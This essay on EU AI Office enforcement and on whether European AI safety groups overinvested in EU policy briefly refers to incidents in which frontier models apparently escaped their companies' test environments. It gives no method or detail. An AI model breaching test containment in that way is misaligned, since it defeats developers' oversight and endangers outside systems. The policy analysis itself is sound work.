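The Office took longer to pursue the incidents themselves. About twelve weeks passed between OpenAI's disclosure and the first press reports of formal questions about it. The Office spent some of that time reading documents the companies had volunteered, and a larger team might have found the gaps sooner. But there is no public evidence that it dropped or postponed a case for lack of staff. Staffing will matter more if the Commission decides to evaluate models, since each evaluation could occupy several specialists for weeks while new models keep appearing.

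Legal uncertainty is the best-documented constraint. Lawyers disagree publicly about the testing exemption, and the Commission would have to defend a fine before the Court of Justice. A careful regulator would collect a lot of evidence before making this its first case. Lawmakers could remove much of the doubt by stating that the exemption ends when a test affects outsiders' systems.

Political will is the hardest to assess, because caution and reluctance look the same from outside. There are reasons to suspect reluctance. The commissioners decide on fines, and they had earlier postponed a penalty for Google, reportedly to avoid American retaliation. Both companies now under scrutiny are also American. But Virkkunen has publicly defended strict oversight and kept pressing for an international agreement on AI security despite opposition from Washington. More staff would not have helped if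 the commissioners shelved proceedings that the Office's specialists had recommended, but no leak or official document has shown that this happened.

If the Commission opens cases on OpenAI and Anthropic and then struggles to evaluate their models, critics of its staffing will have better evidence. If it opens none and gives no legal reason, political reluctance will become the more likely explanation.

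### How to tell whether in-house expertise made a difference

A fine would be weak evidence that the AI Office had used its safety expertise. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the main facts themselves, and METR published its own investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August, so lawyers could build part of a case without the safety unit's help. A promise of better containment would also be weak evidence, because both companies had good reasons to tighten their test environments after such public failures.

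The evidence would be more convincing if the Office found a problem that the company and its outside evaluators had missed. For example, the Office's staff might get a model to show a dangerous ability that the company's tests had not revealed, and the company might then add a safeguard or delay a release. The Office could publish the finding later, leaving out details that would help an attacker.

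Another good sign would be a binding commitment with technical content that the company had not offered at first, such as regular attempts by outsiders to break its test environments. If drafts showed that the Office's specialists had asked for that content, the link to their expertise would be fairly clear. A decision to designate a model below the computing threshold as having systemic risk could also count, if it rested on the Office's own tests and not only on an alert from the Scientific Panel or a contractor's report.

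The closest thing to such evidence so far is the Office's judgement that the companies' voluntary documents were insufficient. To make that judgement, someone had to read technical accounts of the incidents and recognise that important information was missing. But the Commission has not said what was missing or who noticed, and the answers it received have not yet led to a public decision.

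## Have European AI safety organisations put too much into EU policy?

European AI safety organisations have probably not put too much into EU policy. They have perhaps 30 people working on it outside the EU institutions, while about 600 people worldwide do technical research on AI safety. Whether the years of policy work were worthwhile can't yet be judged from the AI Office's enforcement record, because its questions to companies have not led to a public decision. But the reasons for hiring another policy advocate are weaker than they were in 2022, and the Office now has more use for people who can test models.

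### What would count as too much

An organisation has overinvested in EU policy if its next employee or euro would reduce the risk from AI more elsewhere. The average return is a poor guide, because the first few specialists in Brussels could take the best opportunities, such as arguing over how the law should define systemic risk, while the fiftieth may only repeat what officials have already heard. A disappointing law doesn't prove overinvestment either, because other work might have achieved even less.

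Whether European organisations have put too much into EU policy depends on what else they could do. For a European organisation or donor, the main alternatives are technical AI safety research, work with a national body such as Britain's AI Security Institute, and policy work in the United States.

People and money do not move freely between EU policy, US policy and technical research. A lawyer who knows EU procedure can't quickly become a machine learning researcher, and would find it hard to get an influential job in Washington. Some donors pay for work on EU policy because they care about Europe, and might not pay for a laboratory in California instead.

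### From five people to about thirty

In early 2022, people in the effective altruism movement estimated that their community had about five full-time equivalents in total working on EU AI governance. Nobody seems to have published a comparable figure since. The most useful source is *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, a survey from September 2025 that estimates how many people work on AI safety at each of more than 100 organisations.

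The table combines that survey with figures from the organisations themselves. The lower count includes only people whom a source identifies as doing EU AI work. The upper count includes everyone the survey lists at the organisation, whatever country or subject they work on.

| Organisation | Founded | Lower count | Upper count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | 2014 | 2 | 10 |
| The Future Society | 2014 | 2 | 18 |
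| Centre for Future Generations, AI team (now Arq) | 2022 | 8 | 8 |
| SaferAI | 2023 | 0 | 14 |
| CeSIA | 2024 | 0 | 5 |
| AI Standards Lab | 2024 | 0 | 2 |
| **Total** | | **12** | **57** |

The survey omits the Centre for Future Generations, so both figures for the Centre come from its own staff page. If half of the other 49 people in the upper count work mainly on the EU, the total is about 32, or six times the 2022 figure. Half is a guess, and the true share could be much higher or lower.

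The table leaves out Pour Demain, CEPS and interface because they have published no usable figure for this work, and ControlAI because it works mainly in Britain. Talos fellows on placements would add a few more people. The survey also overcounts in places, since its compiler estimated staff numbers from websites. It listed 25 FTE at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre, but a researcher there commented that perhaps a quarter of them worked on the most advanced AI.

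The survey also lists 50 people at the AI Office, more than at any other body in its non-technical half. They are public employees doing jobs that the law created, so they are not part of what safety organisations have put into EU policy. Anyone who left a safety organisation to join the Office is a loss to that organisation, but no one has published a count of those moves.

The whole field grew over the same period. According to the survey, non-technical work on AI safety, such as policy and advocacy, grew from about 100 FTE in 2022 to 500 in 2025, while technical research grew from 300 to 600. Another version of the survey puts non-technical growth at roughly 30% a year. On the first figures, EU work was about 5% of the non-technical total in 2022 and about 6% on the estimate of 32 people. The objection that policy has drawn too many people away from research therefore applies more to the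 whole field than to Europe.

There is also little sign that research organisations gave up their work to lobby Brussels. About half of the people in the upper count work at two older organisations that added European staff, and the rest work at organisations founded in 2022 or later. FAR.AI and METR, which do technical work, added Commission contracts to their existing work. Some of the founders and fellows might otherwise have become researchers, but staff lists would not show this.

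### The original case, and what the companies did

Contributors to the Effective Altruism Forum had set out most of the arguments by early 2022. The EU was writing binding rules, and the Council had just added general-purpose AI to its draft. Supporters of EU work thought that the definitions chosen then could shape industry practice for 15 to 30 years. They also thought that each newcomer could make a large difference, because only about five people were working on the subject.

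They also pointed out that Europeans had better access to Brussels than to Washington. *AI policy careers in the EU*, another forum post, adds that the EU may be the most powerful institution where someone from a small country can build a career.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all signed the Code of Practice, although some people in online discussions had expected them to quit the EU market, or withhold their best models from it, if the rules became too demanding. This was an obvious objection to working on EU policy, since Europe has none of the leading AI developers. Meta refused to sign the Code but still has to comply with the Act.

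This is the best evidence for the original case, but the leading developers had to change less than it seems when they signed, because they already had safety frameworks. The gain comes from commitments that not all of them had made before, such as outside evaluation by default, unredacted frameworks for a regulator, and deadlines for reporting incidents. If the Office enforces these duties, a handful of specialists who helped win or keep them would have been worth many times their salaries.

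The argument that binding law lasts has held up less well. The Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules before most companies had to follow them. It left the rules for frontier models intact, so the safety field lost little. But safety organisations must now spend some of their time defending what they have already won, so every gain in Brussels takes more work.

The argument that too few people work on EU policy is also weaker, because about 30 people can follow the Code, the technical standards and the national governments at once, which five could not have done. A widely read newsletter and a training programme also support their work.

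### Does the Brussels effect work for AI?

Much of the case for EU work rests on the Brussels effect, a term from the legal scholar Anu Bradford. In its de facto form, companies apply EU rules worldwide because running two versions of a product costs more. In its de jure form, other governments copy EU law. If either happens with AI, even a small change to EU law can affect people around the world.

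Early studies were hopeful. Siegmann and Anderljung, the second of whom later helped to lead the drafting of the Code, were particularly confident in 2022, according to a review of the scholarship by Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* Crum himself doubts that AI will follow the example of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. He gives three main reasons:

- Companies can easily adapt AI applications to different countries, whereas a social network is hard to divide.
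- He expects many suppliers, rather than a few giants that carry EU rules around the world with them.
- The Act mostly prescribes procedures and leaves the standards for later, so other countries have little to copy.

He thinks "experimentalist governance" describes the situation better. Under this theory, governments facing the same uncertain problem try different rules, watch each other's results and borrow what works. The EU would then influence other governments but also learn from them.

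Crum's argument is strong for applications such as hiring software and weaker for frontier models. The chairs wrote the Code's safety chapter for about 5 to 15 companies, which is closer to the concentrated market that the Brussels effect depends on. Safety testing is also hard to limit to one market. If selling a model in Europe requires a developer to test whether it can help with biological weapons, the developer has the results for every other market too. It can still release the model differently across markets, by launching later in the EU or leaving out some safeguards elsewhere.

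Company disclosures show a small effect from the AI Act outside the EU. In a Thomson Reuters Foundation study of 2,973 companies, 13% had a formal AI governance framework, 53% of those cited the Act, and 47% of the companies citing it had their headquarters outside the EU (Hajdari, 2026, *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*). Multiplying these percentages gives about 96 non-EU companies, or 3% of the sample. Many of them probably sell in the EU and have to follow the Act there anyway. Citing a law in a disclosure also doesn't show that a company changed its products.

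Few governments have copied the law. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect*, a think-tank article, named Peru as the exception and found only Canada and Brazil drafting similar frameworks. *Is there still a Brussels Effect for artificial intelligence* (2025) judged the effect less apparent for AI than it had been for e-commerce and social media.

Part of the reason may be that the Act depends on other EU laws. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Risk without borders* checked the Act against nine ways of using AI to do harm and found that it thoroughly covers only one, state surveillance. The EU deals with many of the others through separate laws on platforms, cybersecurity and competition, so a country that copied only the AI Act would lack those protections. The institute therefore advised the EU to stop presenting the Act as a ready-made model.

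The institute's count understates how well EU rules cover catastrophic risk. It listed biological and chemical weapons among the barely covered dangers because the Act has only general duties on systemic risk, but the Code turns those duties into compulsory assessments of the risks from weapons and cyberattacks. A foreign government that wants a template for regulating frontier AI would do better to copy the Code than the Act.

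### Similar laws in American states

California, New York and Illinois have since passed frontier AI laws with duties much like the Code's. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank report that runs to June 2026, compared nine texts: six state bills, the Code's safety chapter, the commitments companies made at a summit in Seoul, and a proposal by Anthropic. All nine include risk assessment, measures to reduce the risk, and a safety framework published in some form.

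Fine sees less in common between the laws, pointing out in *CA's SB 53, EU AI Act are both governance frameworks* that most organisations will not have to worry about California's law, whereas the AI Act is a comprehensive framework. Both views can be right, because CSIS compares the state laws only with the EU's rules for frontier models. CSIS also notes that the EU covers more models and a wider range of risks and harms than any of the state laws.

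The dates do not support crediting Brussels with these laws. California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, two months before the Code's first draft. The Seoul commitments date from May 2024. The laws and the Code more likely share duties because the same researchers and company frameworks influenced both. New York later amended its law to match California's, which IAPP's *The new frontier* calls a "Sacramento Effect".

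This makes American work look more attractive. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a US think tank, named California and the US federal government as the two jurisdictions best able to bind frontier developers. Leaving out the EU seems too dismissive now that the leading developers have signed the Code, but the companies are headquartered in California.

In July 2026 Illinois went further than the Code in one respect, by requiring independent audits of developers' safety practices. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that the three laws form a coordinated set, and that companies are likely to follow the strictest common standard wherever their customers are. If so, some of the global effect expected from EU regulation could come from Illinois or California.

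But the Trump administration has tried to stop states from regulating AI, and an executive order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge their laws in court. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center, the order led several states, including Colorado, Utah and Texas, to withdraw or narrow their rules. Congress could also override state laws with a federal law. The US government can threaten the EU with tariffs, but it cannot repeal the AI Act. EU work is therefore partly insurance, and it is most valuable if American regulation fails.

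### Where the EU has little hold

One argument listed against EU work in 2022 was that it would not reach military projects, and this has proved correct. Member states are responsible for defence, and the AI Act excludes military systems. If a defence ministry or an intelligence service builds the most dangerous AI, an expert on the Code can do almost nothing about it.

Testing before release is a more immediate problem. The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic happened inside the companies' own test environments, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies there. American officials see models earlier than the AI Office does. CSIS reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's testing body, has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to assess models before release. These agreements are voluntary, so the companies could presumably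 end them, whereas the AI Office can compel answers.

The US government also showed that it could cut Europeans off from American AI. In June 2026, according to CSIS, it issued an export control directive that blocked non-US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Much of the EU's power over American developers comes from their wish to sell in Europe, and that power shrinks if the US government forbids the sale.

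Critics of EU work also feared that AI safety would become a partisan subject, and that officials who came to understand how powerful AI might become would join the race to build it. Both fears have partly come true. The first is evident in the Trump administration's attacks on effective altruism and in the dispute over the movement's links to the AI Office. As for the second, the *Europe 2031* scenario calls for a large build-out of computing power, although its authors believe that AI could cause human extinction.

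Some of this would have happened without advocates in Brussels. American politicians had their own reasons to attack the movement, and the capabilities of new models would have alarmed European leaders anyway. Still, each extra advocate funded by the same small network makes the charge of undue influence easier to believe.

### If AI develops slowly, or quickly

How much the EU matters may depend on how AI develops. *EU's importance for AI governance is conditional on AI trajectories*, a forum post written while the AI Act was still a proposal, tests a slow and a fast path of AI development against Bradford's five conditions for the de facto Brussels effect. On the slow path, private companies gradually improve their products. On the fast path, governments and a few companies race for a sudden breakthrough that gives the winner most of the gains.

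| Condition | Slow path | Fast path |
|---|---|---|
| The EU wants to regulate | Met | Met |
| Its market is too big to give up | Met | Not met, because winning the race is worth more |
| It has the capacity to regulate | Met | Not met, because national interests block action |
| Companies cannot escape by moving | Met | Not met, because they move or lose to rivals that do |
| Splitting the product is too costly | Met | Met |

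An example with invented numbers illustrates why the market condition fails. Suppose a developer earns €50 billion a year, €10 billion of it in the EU. Following EU rules costs €200 million and delays its next model by a few weeks. On the slow path, the delay matters little, and the company gladly pays €200 million to keep €10 billion.

Suppose that on the fast path, the first company to reach the breakthrough gains €1,000 billion, and the delay lowers this developer's chance of being first by two percentage points. Its expected loss is €20 billion, twice its yearly revenue in the EU. The largest possible fine, 3% of €50 billion, is €1.5 billion. A company that cared only about money would ignore the rules or leave the EU market.

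The condition about moving is less convincing, because a developer that moves its laboratory to Texas still has to follow the AI Act if it sells to Europeans. The forum post's author also accepted that speed and government control are separate, and had combined them to keep the scenarios simple. AI could advance very quickly while companies still sell each new model to the public, and the EU would then keep its leverage until the leading developer decided to stop selling.

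The present looks most like that mixture. The leading models are commercial products, as on the slow path. But *Europe 2031* says that AI now produces most of the software at leading laboratories and is starting to run its own research. The June directive was the kind of government intervention the fast path assumes.

Speed also affects which kind of EU work is worth doing. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and could enforce its rules for models from August 2026, five years and four months later. A new law on the same timetable would not be enforceable until 2032. Someone who expects a breakthrough before then should put little effort into new legislation, but could still work on how the Office and the Commission use their existing powers.

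On the slow path, new legislation makes more sense. Legislators would have time to close the gap for internal testing, and other countries could see whether the Code works before borrowing from it.

### Where the next person or euro would go

**Technical research** is useful on either path and in any country. A better test for deception, for example, would help American testers as well as companies that follow the Code. The field is much larger than the EU policy field, but it is small relative to the number of unsolved problems. A European who could do this research well should probably not give it up to write position papers.

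It is less clear that they should refuse a technical job at the AI Office. The office needs people who can judge companies' answers, and because so few AI experts hold EU citizenship, it can't easily replace a candidate who says no.

National governments offer something similar with fewer obstacles. A researcher who wants to test models this year would probably do better at Britain's institute, which has a larger technical team and hires faster, although it can't compel companies to cooperate as the Office can.

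US policy may have the highest stakes, because most leading developers are there. A well-connected American in Sacramento could well achieve more than another advocate in Brussels. For a European without those connections, the options are much closer, and Brussels may be better. Donors face fewer barriers than job seekers, so the argument for shifting to American work applies more to their money than to European staff.

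The choice of job within the EU may matter as much as the choice between these fields. *More EAs should consider working for the EU*, a forum post in favour of such careers, warns that most Commission jobs have fairly low impact, but says a few officials have near-exclusive control over whole chapters of a proposed law or over very large budgets. It found that such control depended more on being in the right unit than on seniority. Two fellowships, one filling a post in the safety unit and the other in an unrelated directorate, would count equally in a total of people working on "EU policy", but they are very different investments.

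### What funders and researchers say

No major funder or European safety organisation appears to have said outright that the field overinvested in EU policy. Their silence is weak evidence that it didn't, since organisations that depend on this funding have little reason to call it excessive. People in the field do ask the question in public. On 10 December 2025, BlueDot Impact held an evening event in Brussels on whether the EU could shape global AI safety, which 62 people attended, according to the event page.

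Judging by their calls for proposals, funders do not appear to be withdrawing from EU policy. Coefficient Giving, the largest donor to Talos, invited applications for AI governance projects until January 2026, according to the listing *Request for Proposals*. Grants were typically $200,000 to $2 million a year, with no geographic restriction, so EU projects had to compete with American and British ones. If Coefficient published how many of each it funded, outsiders could see how it ranks them.

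Groups that work on fundamental rights have a different reason to question where the money goes. The European AI & Society Fund's *5 lessons from our grantmaking and field building to take into 2026* reports €2.4 million in new grants across Europe in 2025, about a third of what the Centre for Future Generations alone spent that year on all its subjects. One of the Fund's programmes on accountability for harmful AI drew a record 325 proposals. A donor worried about both AI safety and fundamental rights might find better unfunded projects there.

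European think tanks have started to ask for more science alongside regulation. In its report on AI preparedness, the Centre for Future Generations included investment in basic safety research among its urgent recommendations, because a government needs research capability to be credible on technical questions and to influence global standards. The report does not call for cuts to policy work.

*Europe 2031* is the sharpest challenge to the current balance. One of its authors is Alex Petropoulos, who was also one of the two researchers who had pressed the Commission to hire an outside scientist. The paper strongly supports the Code of Practice, but argues that Europe can't reduce the risks of AI, or do much else about AI, until it has something that other powers need. It calls Europe's current response ten to a hundred times too small and "aimed at the wrong target". Petropoulos and his co-authors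 are looking for talent and donors to change that response. They criticise European governments more than safety organisations, but if they succeed, some of the people and money now devoted to safety rules will move to industrial strategy.

The forum post *Europe 2031 a response and call for open ended inquiry* questions whether that would make anyone safer. Its author warns that building huge data centres with American companies could speed up frontier AI, give those companies more power and undermine EU standards, while drawing money and attention away from other responses. A commenter added that Europe already has leverage through its market and through ASML, the Dutch maker of machines that chip factories depend on. If the commenter is right, people who know how to use the EU's existing powers are more valuable than the scenario implies.
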